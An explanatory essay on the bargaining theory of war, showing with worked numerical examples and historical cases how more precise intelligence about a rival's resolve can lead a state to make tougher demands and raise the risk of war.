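# Why better intelligence about a rival's resolve can make war more likely

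## Resolve, intelligence and how bargaining ends in war

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states that want the same thing, such as a border province, can divide it by talking or by fighting. Because both lose lives and money by fighting, theorists ask why the two governments did not agree beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would produce. One standard answer is that each government is unsure how far it can push the other before the other fights. Some theorists argue that somewhat better intelligence about a rival can make war more likely, because it can embolden a cautious government to demand more than the rival will accept. The common expectation is that better intelligence makes war less likely, because it reduces each government's uncertainty about the other.

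Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, date the bargaining theory of war to the mid-1990s and credit it mainly to the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. Before that, scholars mostly explained a war by what one side hoped to gain from it, such as territory or prestige. Lake and Wan point out that many pairs of states have real conflicts of interest, but very few of them fight. The bargaining theory has since replaced the older view in widely used textbooks.

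### A gamble that costs both sides

Suppose the province is worth 1 to each of two states, A and B, and that they can split it in any proportion. If they go to war, A wins with some probability and takes everything; otherwise B takes everything. Each side also pays a cost, win or lose. What a state expects from fighting is then its chance of winning minus its cost of war. This is its war payoff, and it will reject any deal worth less. (Students who meet the model in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, learn that they can also read the chance of winning as the share of the province a state would hold once the fighting stops. The arithmetic comes out the same.)

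The two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, so their war payoffs add up to 1 minus both costs. Peace leaves the whole prize to divide, so some divisions give each side more than its war payoff. These divisions make up the bargaining range, and its width equals the sum of the two costs.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two players may keep $100 if they agree on how to share it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

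That makes war a puzzle. Fearon argues that even a state that expects to gain from fighting would gain more from the same result without the fighting, and its rival would lose less. He therefore considers it insufficient to say, as historians often do, that the leaders who began a war wanted it and thought the gamble was worth the losses. To explain war between rational states, we have to identify what kept them from a bargain that both would have preferred.

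The result depends on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild. There must be one true probability of victory, whatever each side believes about it. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. And the prize must divide finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. The third assumption looks the weakest, because some prizes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian war, for example, was set off by a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. But states can make up the difference with money or with concessions elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a range exists even when the prize is indivisible or when leaders like to gamble. Two claimants could toss a coin for the throne,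 weighted to match their odds in battle, and both would avoid the losses of fighting, but the loser of the toss could still go to war.

Theorists call this a commitment problem, and it is one of two obstacles that Fearon thinks can stop rational states from settling. The other is private information, meaning that a state knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that its rival does not, and has reason to misstate them. Intelligence about a rival bears on this second obstacle, but Powell warns against blaming every war on private information. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders grew more confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy, and this better understanding of him brought them closer to war. The standard models of private information do not cover such wars, because in those models a state always prefers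 buying off a rival it understands perfectly to fighting it.

### Two kinds of rival

Resolve is a state's willingness to fight rather than concede. In the model, high resolve means a low cost of war, and Fearon measures that cost relative to the value of the prize. A state that expects heavy losses may therefore still have a low cost of war if it regards the disputed province as sacred.

In a numerical example, states A and B each win a war with probability 0.5, and both know it. A's cost of war is 0.1, so its war payoff is 0.4. B's cost is 0.05 if it is resolute and 0.35 if it is irresolute, which gives it a war payoff of 0.45 or 0.15. Only B knows which type it is. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) analyses the same game with variables in place of these numbers, and distinguishes it from the case where B's military strength is the secret. B's strength would affect A's own prospects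 in a war, but B's resolve does not, so A expects 0.4 from fighting either type.

The bargaining has a single round, in which A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for some share of the province and B either accepts what is left or fights. Fearon describes the demand as a fait accompli, in which A grabs some territory and B must accept the loss or go to war. Baliga and Sjöström borrow an example from the historian Geoffrey Blainey. In January 1778 Joseph of Austria sent troops into Bavaria, sure that the old and gouty Frederick of Prussia would not fight over it, but Frederick did. Real negotiations usually have more rounds, but the set-up is still in use. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) start from "the canonical crisis-bargaining setup" in *Learning When to Fight*, their study of states that spend resources to learn their own strength in secret.

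B accepts whenever the remainder is worth at least its war payoff. A resolute B needs 0.45, so it accepts any demand up to 0.55. An irresolute B needs only 0.15 and accepts any demand up to 0.85. If A knows which B it faces, the rest is easy. It demands 0.55 from a resolute rival and 0.85 from an irresolute one, B accepts, and there is no war. Either deal beats the 0.4 that A would expect from fighting. (B ends up with exactly its war payoff, because A moves first and can claim the whole saving from peace for itself.)

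### The two-thirds threshold

If A does not know whether B is resolute, only two demands are worth considering. Both types of B accept the safe demand of 0.55, but only an irresolute B accepts the tough demand of 0.85. Asking for less than 0.55 gets A less without making war any less likely. Asking for something between 0.55 and 0.85 carries the same risk of war as 0.85 and gets A less from an irresolute B. Both types fight if A demands more than 0.85.

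A believes that B is resolute with probability q. The safe demand gives A 0.55 for certain. The tough demand gives A 0.85 with probability 1 − q and its war payoff of 0.4 with probability q, for an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.45q. This is more than 0.55 as long as q is below two thirds.

Comparing A's possible gain and loss gives the same threshold. A gains 0.30 from the tough demand if B is irresolute and loses 0.15 if B is resolute, because A then gets 0.4 from war instead of 0.55 from a deal. The gain is twice the loss, so A makes the tough demand until a resolute B is twice as likely as an irresolute one.

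| Probability that B is resolute | Worth of safe demand | Worth of tough demand | A's choice | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.76 | tough | 20% |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.67 | tough | 40% |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.58 | tough | 60% |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.535 | safe | 0 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.445 | safe | 0 |

In the last column, the chance of war rises as A grows more convinced that B is resolute, because A keeps making the tough demand of a rival who is increasingly likely to refuse it. War is most likely, at about 67%, when A puts the probability that B is resolute just below two thirds. Just above two thirds, A drops the tough demand and the chance of war falls to zero.

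When A makes the tough demand and meets a resolute B, neither side has made a mistake. A has lost a bet that was good on average. The war destroys 0.15 of value, the two sides' costs combined, and all of that loss falls on A, because a resolute B gets 0.45 whether it accepts the safe demand or fights. A takes the risk because the safe demand would also give 0.45 to an irresolute B, which would have settled for 0.15. Powell describes the same dilemma for a state making an offer, where a larger offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the state that makes it. In these models, intelligence affects the chance of war by changing how much risk A accepts for a better deal.

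In general, the threshold is the difference between B's two possible costs divided by the sum of B's higher cost and A's own, which here is 0.30 divided by 0.45. As Baliga and Sjöström remark, it does not depend on the odds of victory, so it is the same for a strong A and a weak A. If A's cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold falls to about 46%, and A plays safe over a much wider range of beliefs. If A's cost falls almost to zero, A gambles until it is about 86% sure that B is resolute.

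The same gamble arises when there are more than two kinds of rival. Fearon lets B's cost take any value in a continuous range and proves that, if A's own cost is small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war. For example, if B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4 and A's cost is still 0.1, A could demand 0.5 with no risk of war. But under Fearon's formula, A's best demand is 0.65, which carries a 37.5% chance of war.

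### Reports and beliefs

A cannot learn whether B is resolute by asking. An irresolute B that persuaded A it was resolute would face the safe demand instead of the tough one and gain 0.30, so it has an incentive to lie. A has to find out by other means, such as intercepted cables or a source in B's defence ministry.

The models represent this effort as a report that indicates whether B is resolute or irresolute and is sometimes wrong. Its precision is how often it matches the truth. With two kinds of rival, a report with a precision of 50% is no more informative than a coin toss, and one with a precision of 100% shows for certain which kind B is. *The Paradox of Intelligence*, a paper on a conference programme for January 2027, uses a similar set-up, in which one of two nuclear powers receives a noisy signal of the other's resolve and capabilities. There, too, better intelligence means a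 more precise signal.

When a report comes in, A has to combine it with its prior belief, the probability it already gave to B being resolute. It can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose A's prior belief is 60%, and its intelligence service delivers a report with a precision of 70% that B is irresolute. In 100 such crises, B would be resolute in 60, and the service would wrongly report it as irresolute in 30% of those, or 18. B would be irresolute in the other 40, and the service would correctly report this in 70% of those, or 28. A would read "irresolute" in 46 crises, and B would be resolute in 18 of them, so A's belief that B is resolute should drop from 60% to 18/46, or about 39%.

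A's estimate stays above 30%, the figure that the precision alone would suggest, because A started at 60%. With a precision of 50%, the same calculation gives 30 cases out of 50, or 60%, so the report leaves A's estimate unchanged.

A applies the same rule to its new belief as to its old one. It would have demanded 0.85 at 60%, and it still does at 39%, so this report doesn't change its demand. A report changes A's demand only if it moves A's belief across the two-thirds line, in either direction.

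## The case that better intelligence prevents war

Many scholars who accept the bargaining theory of war expect better intelligence about a rival's resolve to prevent wars. If a state goes to war because it misjudged what its rival would accept, better intelligence could have let it ask for the right amount and get it. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who wrote in 2010, "If uncertainty leads to cooperation failure, then information can lead to conflict resolution."

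### Why the rival cannot simply tell the truth

Fearon thinks uncertainty alone is not enough to explain a war. Both governments lose by fighting, so they have good reason to clear up a misunderstanding beforehand, and something must stop them from doing so. To find out what, Fearon adds a step to the bargaining model. Before A makes its demand, B can announce whatever it likes about which interests it would fight for. An irresolute B gains by seeming resolute, so it would copy any announcement that won a smaller demand, and A would learn nothing from it. Unless A picks its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and war is as likely as if B had said nothing.

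Fearon sees this at work in July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government could not accept Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier Jagow, the German secretary of state, had cabled London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because Germany would look like the aggressor if others learned how far it was backing Austria. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany found it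 harder to back down.

B can make its warnings more believable with costly signals, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance, or staking its leaders' reputation at home on standing firm. But A learns something from such a signal only if an irresolute B would hesitate to send it, and the signals that meet this condition tend to be dangerous in themselves. Fearon concludes that costly signals will not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it.

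Secret intelligence seems to offer a way around the problem. B's incentive to exaggerate gives A reason to doubt a speech by B's foreign minister, but not an intercepted cable that B did not mean A to read. Fearon thinks that German leaders might have avoided the First World War if they could have asked Britain and Russia about their intentions and believed the answers. By this reasoning, a good source inside either government would have served them just as well.

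### Disagreement about strength

A state can also be wrong about who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", and Fearon uses the $100 game to show how that could happen. Each player pays $20 to fight. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. The same is true if each puts their chance of winning at 80% and so expects $60. At 70% each expects $50, and only an even split satisfies both.

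Blainey blamed such optimism on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", including patriotic fervour and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. Fearon asks whether rational governments could disagree in this way, and argues that they could only if they had different information. Two rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate, and each should treat its rival's confidence as a hint that the rival knows something. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and then find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

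Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 without sharing what they knew. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, and its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised over Korea and Manchuria if Russia had done the same. But Russia saw no need to, because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not correct this by saying its army was good, since the Russians had no reason to believe it. Britain, a recent ally of Japan, knew the Japanese forces better and did not share most observers' view of them.

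The case fits the standard view well if Russia is the state that learns more. Japan already had excellent intelligence about Russia and used it to plan an effective offensive.

Fearon accepts only part of Blainey's claim. Two states can agree exactly on the odds of victory and still fight, because one may not know how much the other values the prize or minds losses. In the game between A and B, both know that each has an even chance of winning, yet A still risks war. To prevent war as the standard view describes, an intelligence service may therefore have to learn about a rival's resolve as well as its army.

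### Learning by fighting and learning by spying

If ignorance about strength starts wars, fighting should help to end them, because battles show who is stronger. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* attributes to Blainey the view that fighting eventually brings expectations into line with reality. In the $100 game, suppose both players think they have an 80% chance of winning and go to war. After some defeats, A lowers its estimate to 40%, while B still puts its own chance at 80%. If more fighting would again cost each of them $20, A now expects $20 from it and B expects $60. Together they need only $80 of the $100, so they can settle. They can still disagree about the odds, as long as the disagreement is small enough relative to the costs of fighting.

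Several political scientists turned this into a theory of how wars end. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner wrote in 2002 that if hidden information often leads to war, then "fighting the war can lead to peace". Werner and Amy Yuen argued in 2005 that a settlement is more likely to last when the battles before it had consistent results, because both sides then expect a similar outcome if fighting resumes. In a 2003 review of this literature, Dan Reiter wrote that combat can "reduce uncertainty by providing information about the actual balance of power". He expected both sides' estimates to converge as they watched the same battles, making an agreement more likely.

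*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), however, describes the battlefield as a noisy source of information, and points out that states can also reveal a great deal by what they do at the bargaining table. Fighting is a very destructive way to learn, too, which is why spying is attractive. An essay in the magazine Engelsberg Ideas sets out the case that competent intelligence agencies could supply the missing facts in peacetime, so that governments would understand one another well enough to find reasonable compromises: "Armed with reasonable knowledge, they will not have to take up arms." Agencies might also learn what a rival plans to do with its forces, which matters when a government can count the other side's tanks but can't tell whether they are there for defence.

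The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Spies frighten the states they spy on, because preparing to steal secrets can look like preparing to attack. Good intelligence can also reveal an opportunity to strike. The essay cites Israel's decision to launch the Six-Day War in 1967, which rested partly on excellent intelligence about the Arab armies. It concludes that the effect depends on relations between the states, since rivals can tolerate spying when their dealings are predictable but find it alarming when they already fear the worst. The essay's argument that better intelligence can prevent war also depends on good information reaching policymakers on all sides.

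The standard view helps explain why democracies rarely go to war with each other. Their politics are open, which gives foreign governments more information, and Lake and Wan count this explanation among the achievements of bargaining theory. By 2025 people were applying the same reasoning to states competing to develop advanced AI. A government in that position may be able to estimate a rival's computing capacity but not what the rival's systems can do. They expected more shared knowledge to reduce the risk of war overall, but conceded that transparency could backfire if it alarmed a government about its rival's progress.

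### Reed's model and test

Reed (2003) made the link between uncertainty and war precise in *Information, Power, and War*. In the model, a challenger makes a single demand of a defender without knowing the least the defender would accept. Fey and Ramsay (2011) note that Fearon and Reed used the same game, but Fearon's challenger is unsure of the defender's cost of war, while Reed's is unsure who would win. As Fey summarises the result, war becomes less likely if the challenger's best guess (the mean of its belief) stays the same while the spread of possibilities around it (the variance) narrows.

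Suppose A's cost of war is 0.1 and B's is 0.2, and both states know this. Only B knows A's true chance of winning, which A thinks is equally likely to be anything between 20% and 80%. B will accept any demand up to A's true chance of winning plus 0.2. If A raises its demand by 0.01, it gains 0.01 whenever B still accepts, but B fights in a few more cases. In each of those cases A loses 0.3, the two sides' combined costs. The expected gain and loss balance when A demands 0.7. B refuses that demand if A's true chance of winning is below 50%, so the chance of war is 50%.

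Suppose A learns enough to narrow the range to between 30% and 70%, with its best guess still at 50%. Because the same possibilities are now spread over a smaller range, raising the demand by 0.01 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of war, compared with about 1.7 under the wider range. A therefore lowers its demand to 0.6, and the chance of war falls to 25%. If the range narrows again, to between 35% and 65%, A demands 0.55, which B will accept whatever the truth is.

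A can eliminate the risk of war without knowing the odds exactly. If every value in the range is equally likely, the range only has to be no wider than the two sides' combined costs. States that expect a very costly war can therefore avoid it with much rougher intelligence than states that expect a less costly one. Reed's result holds only if the best guess stays the same, and Fey's reply starts from the fact that a real report usually changes it.

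Reed also tested the idea statistically, using it to compare two older theories of power and war. Balance-of-power theory holds that states are safest when they are about equally strong, because neither can expect an easy victory. Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with a dominant one. Reed argues that uncertainty varies with the balance of power. When one state is far stronger, both can see who would win, but when they are nearly equal, each can more easily misjudge the other. Reed found in both formal and statistical analyses that information gaps are greatest, and militarised conflict more likely, near parity.

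This supports the standard view only indirectly. Reed could observe states' capabilities but not what their leaders believed, and near-equals may fight more often for other reasons. The test also concerns uncertainty about strength, so it leaves open whether governments that know more about a rival's resolve fight less. Part of the difficulty comes from the theory itself. Lake and Wan point out that if states fight because of facts they hide from each other, scholars will not be able to see those facts either. They draw on Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), which argues that the cause of war lies in the error term, the part of a statistical model that its measured variables leave unexplained.

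### A rival who is probably irresolute

The two-type game shows how good a report about resolve must be to prevent any wars. With the same payoffs as before, A's safe demand is 0.55 and its tough demand is 0.85. A makes the tough demand as long as it puts the probability that B is resolute below two thirds. Suppose A initially puts that probability at 40%. Without a report, A makes the tough demand, and the chance of war is 40%.

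Suppose B is resolute in 40 of 100 such crises. An intelligence service with a precision of 70% correctly reports "resolute" in 28 of those 40 and wrongly reports it in 18 of the other 60. B is therefore resolute in 28 of the 46 crises with such a report, or 61%. That is still below two thirds, so A makes the tough demand, as it does after a report of "irresolute". A goes to war in 40 of the 100 crises, the same number as without the service.

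At a precision of 75%, A receives 30 correct reports of "resolute" and 15 false ones, so after such a report it believes there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is resolute. The two demands are then worth the same to A, and the table is based on A choosing the safe one. In the other 55 crises the service reports "irresolute" and A makes the tough demand. The rival is actually resolute in 10 of these, and they are the only crises that still end in war.

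| Precision of the report | A's belief after "resolute" | A's demand after "resolute" | Average war risk | Average payoff to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | tough | 40% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 50% | tough | 40% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 61% | tough | 40% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 67% | safe | 10% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 73% | safe | 8% | 0.682 |
| 90% | 86% | safe | 4% | 0.706 |
| 100% | 100% | safe | 0 | 0.73 |

When the service is at least 75% accurate, the average war risk is the chance that B is resolute and the service misses it. This risk falls steadily to zero as the service improves.

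At a precision of 75% the service has prevented three quarters of A's wars, but A is no better off than with no service. The benefit goes to the 15 irresolute rivals that the service mistook for resolute ones. Each keeps 0.45 of the province when it would have settled for 0.15, and their combined gain equals everything the two sides save by avoiding 30 wars.

The surer A is at the outset that B will back down, the more precise a report must be before A will switch to the safe demand. If A had started with a 20% belief that B would fight, it would need a report with a precision of about 89%. At 60%, it would need only about 57%.

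### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people argue that better intelligence prevents war, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The most secure part of this case is that perfect information prevents wars caused by private information. If A knows exactly what B will accept, it demands exactly that, and B agrees. Fey, who criticises the standard view, accepts this and finds that the risk of war must vanish as uncertainty does. The claim does not cover wars with other causes, such as Powell's case of Britain in 1939.

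A stronger claim is that better information lowers the average war risk, meaning the probability of war averaged over all the reports that might arrive. A government would want to know this before paying for a better intelligence service. The table supports the claim for a prior belief of 40%, where the risk never rises as precision improves. But the claim does not follow from the fact that perfect information brings peace, because the risk could rise before it falls to zero. Reed's result does not establish it either, because Reed holds the best guess fixed.

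The strongest claim is that every informative report lowers the risk of war, which would mean that the average risk falls too. This claim fails even in this example. It concerns the risk after a particular report, which is what matters to a minister who has just received one. At a precision of 60%, a report of "resolute" raises A's belief that its rival is resolute from 40% to 50%. A still makes the tough demand, so the risk of war is 50%. The report causes no extra wars, because A would have made the same demand without it. After a report of "irresolute" the risk is about 31%, and the average over both reports is still 40%. Both reports lower the risk only at a precision of 75% or more, to zero after "resolute" and to 18% or less after "irresolute".

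Scholars who hold the standard view do not always say which claim they are defending. Reiter expects combat to make agreement more likely, which sounds like a claim about every battle, or at least the average one. Kydd wrote that information "can" resolve conflicts, which is true if it sometimes does. Fearon's argument commits him only to the claim about perfect information.

The average risk of war cannot rise in this example because A starts out making the tough demand and would never ask for more. Any report A receives either leaves its demand unchanged or makes A more cautious.

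## How a better report can lead to a tougher demand and a war

If A starts out more worried that B is resolute, the same kind of intelligence can cause wars. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but A puts the probability that B is resolute at 75%. This is above the two-thirds threshold, so without a report A makes the safe demand and there is no war. A report of "resolute" would only make A surer of that choice. But a report of "irresolute" may lead A to demand 0.85, and if the report is wrong, B will fight rather than give up that much.

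### When A begins to act on the reports

If B is resolute in 75 of 100 crises, a service with a precision of 55% wrongly reports "irresolute" in 45% of those 75, or about 34, and correctly reports it in 55% of the other 25, or about 14. An "irresolute" report therefore lowers A's belief that B is resolute from 75% to about 71%. That is still above two thirds, so A makes the safe demand, as it would have without a report.

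A switches to the tough demand when its belief falls below two thirds. This happens when, among the rivals that the service reports as irresolute, there are fewer than two resolute ones for every irresolute one. If the precision is r, the service reports "irresolute" for 75 × (1 − r) resolute rivals and 25 × r irresolute ones. The ratio is exactly two to one when

75 × (1 − r) = 2 × 25 × r,

which gives r = 75/125, or 60%. At that precision the service reports "irresolute" in 45 crises, and B is in fact resolute in 30 of them. The two demands are then worth the same to A.

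If the service gets even slightly better than this, A makes the tough demand after every report of "irresolute". The 30 resolute rivals in that group all fight, so the average war risk jumps from zero to 30%. In the table, A makes the safe demand when both demands are equally good for it, and B's payoff is an average over both types.

| Precision of the report | A's belief after "irresolute" | A's demand after "irresolute" | Average war risk | Average payoff to A | Average payoff to B |
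|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | safe | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 67% | safe | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| just over 60% | just under 67% | tough | 30% | 0.55 | 0.405 |
| 80% | 43% | tough | 15% | 0.5875 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 14% | tough | about 4% | 0.616 | 0.379 |
| 100% | 0 | tough | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Above 60% accuracy, the average war risk is again the chance that B is resolute and the service misses it, which here is 75% multiplied by the service's error rate. The risk falls as accuracy rises, but it reaches zero only when the service is never wrong. Every service between 60% and 100% accuracy therefore makes war more likely than having no service.

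The 60% figure depends on A's prior belief that B will fight. If that belief is 70%, just above the threshold, a report with a precision of about 54% is enough to change A's demand, and the war risk jumps to 32%. If it is 90%, the report needs a precision of about 82%, and the war risk jumps to 16%. When A is surer that B will fight, it needs a more precise report before it gambles, and a more precise report is wrong less often.

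A report can raise the risk of war even when it leaves A more certain about B. A starts out 75% confident that B is resolute. At a precision of 80%, a report of "irresolute" lowers that to 43%, which is close to even odds, so A is less certain than before. At 90%, the same report lowers it to 25%, so A is as confident that B is irresolute as it used to be that B was resolute. At 95%, it falls to 14%. A then knows more about its rival than it did at the start, yet this crisis has a 14% chance of ending in war, where it had none before.

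This illustrates Fey's objection to Reed, because the report changed A's best guess and A changed its demand in response. Fey finds an early version of the idea in a 1979 article by Donald Wittman, who argued that when one side becomes more likely to win, it asks for more and its opponent will accept less, so a settlement may become easier or harder to reach. Fey adds a model in which rational governments learn from unreliable signals.

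### What each side gains and loses

At a precision of 80%, the service reports "resolute" in 65 of the 100 crises. It is right in 60 of them and wrong in 5, and A makes the safe demand in all 65. The service reports "irresolute" in the other 35, and A demands 0.85. B accepts in the 20 crises where it is irresolute and fights in the 15 where it is resolute.

Compared with the safe demand, A gains 0.30 in each of the 20 crises and loses 0.15 in each of the 15 wars. Averaged over all 100 crises, A gains 0.06 and loses 0.0225, so its expected payoff rises by 0.0375, from 0.55 to 0.5875. B's average payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.39. Only the irresolute rivals that the service identifies correctly lose, since a resolute B gets 0.45 either way.

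With intelligence, B loses an average of 0.06 per crisis and A gains 0.0375. The remaining 0.0225 is lost to wars that would not otherwise have happened, which occur in 15 of every 100 crises and each cost the two states a combined 0.15. A still has reason to have an intelligence service, because the decision is its own and it gains overall.

A would want the reports even without doing these sums, because they cannot lower its average payoff. B's answer doesn't depend on what A knows, so A could ignore every report, make the safe demand each time and still collect 0.55. It makes the tough demand only when it expects to do better than that. But the reports can greatly harm others while barely helping A. Just above a precision of 60%, A gains almost nothing from its intelligence service, 30 crises in 100 end in war, and the irresolute rivals bear all the losses.

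A resolute B refuses the tough demand because it knows that fighting is worth more to it than the 0.15 on offer. B may well realise that A has underestimated it, but A has no reason to believe B if it says so. Baliga and Sjöström describe war in games like this one as wasteful but necessary for screening, which means separating resolute rivals from irresolute ones. Here the report separates them only partly, and their responses to the tough demand complete the separation. If resolute rivals gave way too, A could demand 0.85 of everyone.

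When B refuses, A learns for certain that B is resolute and wishes it had asked for 0.55. The political scientist Philip Arena built the same regret into a teaching exercise in Duck of Minerva's *Classroom Activity* (2014). Students decide how much of a neighbour's territory to seize. They can take 60% and be sure of peace, or take 90% and face a 65% chance of a war that would be worth the same to them as acquiring 50%. Most took 90%, which was the right choice because it is worth 64% on average. Those who ended up in what Arena calls "a war no one wanted" would have been better off with 60%.

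It is easy to add an intelligence service to the exercise. Suppose the chance of war after the larger seizure is 80% instead of 65%. That seizure is now worth 58% on average, so a sensible student takes 60% and avoids the risk of war. A report that the neighbour will back down, from a source that is right only 58% of the time, lowers the student's estimate of the chance of war to about 74%. That is just enough to make the larger seizure worth more than 60% on average. The effect therefore does not depend on the particular numbers for A and B.

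Philosophers and economists have long known that a person deciding alone can't lose by learning more for free, but a state can lose if its rival reacts to what it has learned. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, presents a model in which an attacker may turn down free information. The attacker receives a first report on whether it would win and how long the war would last. It can then choose to find out the truth, and the defender sees whether it does. The attacker may then challenge the defender, who concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the attacker can still back down.

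An attacker that knows the truth will fight only if it is strong and the war will be short, so the defender can safely resist in every other case. An attacker that stopped at an encouraging first report might fight a war it would have avoided had it known better, so a defender that dreads a long war will make concessions to it. But because this attacker knows less, it sometimes challenges a defender that would rather fight than concede, and war follows. Lindsey concludes that attackers tend to keep collecting information after bad news and stop after good news, which makes war more likely.

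Lindsey opens with the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1994. American officials were confident that North Korea would lose a war, but they feared that its leaders did not know this, since subordinates might be afraid to tell them. The crisis ended with a deal in which the United States promised North Korea two reactors worth $4–5 billion. Lindsey argues that the Americans would not have had to offer anything if they had been sure that the North Korean leaders understood the military balance. The case shows how a government can profit from seeming ignorant, but not that North Korea's leaders chose to be ignorant, because the evidence concerns what American officials feared. This incentive to seem ignorant does not arise for A and B as long as B's answer depends only on what A's demand leaves it.

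### Arms or intelligence

*Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), by Arena and Scott Wolford, presents the best-known model of a state that pays for its intelligence. The state does not know its opponent's military strength. Before bargaining, it divides its resources between arms and intelligence. It then receives a noisy signal of the opponent's strength, which is more accurate the more the state has spent on intelligence, and uses it to decide what to demand.

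They find that more accurate information can make war less likely when the state is optimistic, meaning that it expects its opponent to be weak, and more likely when it is pessimistic and expects a strong opponent. They also find that the state often does not choose the division of resources that would minimise the risk of war.

Their uncertainty is about the opponent's strength, whereas A's is about B's resolve. A simplified game shows why optimists and pessimists respond differently when strength is unknown. Suppose that A has a 60% chance of beating a weak B and a 40% chance of beating a strong B, and that war costs each side 0.1. A strong B expects 0.5 from war and will accept a demand of up to 0.5. A weak B expects 0.3 and will accept up to 0.7. If A demands 0.7 and B is weak, A gains 0.2 compared with the safe demand of 0.5. If B is strong, A must fight a war worth only 0.3 to it, and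 loses 0.2 by the same comparison. Because the gain and the loss are equal, A demands 0.7 whenever it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong.

The table shows the average war risk for an optimistic A, which initially believes there is a 40% chance that B is strong, and a pessimistic A, which starts at 60%.

| Precision of the report | Optimistic A | Pessimistic A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0 |
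| just over 60% | 16% | 24% |
| 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The optimist starts with the tough demand and may ask for less after a report that B is strong, while the pessimist starts with the safe demand and may ask for more after a report that B is weak. An intelligence service with a precision just over 60% leads to fewer wars for the optimist and more for the pessimist, even though both get information of the same quality.

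The same game suggests why a state would not choose the safest way to spend its money. Suppose the pessimistic A can afford only one of two programmes. An intelligence service with a precision of 80% would raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. New weapons that add 3 percentage points to its chance of winning, whatever B's strength, would raise it to 0.53. With the weapons, A could demand slightly more but would have no new reason to gamble, so the risk of war would stay at zero. With the intelligence service, the risk would be 12%. A buys the intelligence because it is maximising its own expected payoff, and the losses from war are only one part of that calculation.

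Better intelligence can therefore be worth its cost to a government and still cause wars, so a government's demand for it is not evidence that it will keep the peace. This also matters for arms control because, in the example, buying intelligence is more dangerous than buying weapons, the opposite of what people often assume. However, the example leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that B arms itself in response or that A's new weapons frighten someone into attacking first.

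Fey calls Arena and Wolford's article perhaps the closest to *Learning to Fight*, and summarises one of its results more narrowly. A state can rationally choose a level of intelligence spending that makes it possible to receive a signal after which war is more likely than if it had spent nothing. Fey's own model has no such choice, and the risk of war can still rise when information arrives, so the effect does not depend on a trade-off between arms and intelligence. A also gets its reports free in the main example.

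### Is poor intelligence to blame?

Every war in the main example begins with a false report, since A demands 0.85 of a resolute B only when the service has called it irresolute. An obvious objection is that these wars therefore come from bad intelligence, and that the remedy is even better intelligence. Engelsberg Ideas expresses the thought behind this objection when it describes agencies as finding hidden information so that decision makers are "not operating in the dark".

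The objection is right when A's intelligence is already good. If the precision of A's service improves from 80% to 95%, the average war risk falls from 15% to about 4%, and with perfect information it would fall to zero. A government that already has a good service can therefore expect fewer wars if it makes that service excellent.

But false reports alone don't explain the wars. A service with a precision of 55% is wrong in 45 crises out of 100 and causes no wars, because A ignores it. If a government upgrades to a service with a precision of 80%, the number of false reports per 100 crises falls to 20, but the number of wars rises from zero to 15. False reports from the better service are dangerous because it is usually right, so A has good reason to act on them.

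A knows how often its intelligence service is wrong, and its calculation already allows for this. If the service correctly told ministers that there was a 43% chance that B would fight, instead of reporting "irresolute", they would still make the tough demand. At that belief, the tough demand is worth 0.66 to A on average, compared with 0.55 for the safe one. After a war, an official inquiry would find the false report and might well call it an intelligence failure. Yet a government that followed the service's advice in all 35 such crises would be better off than one that ignored it, despite fighting in 15 of them.

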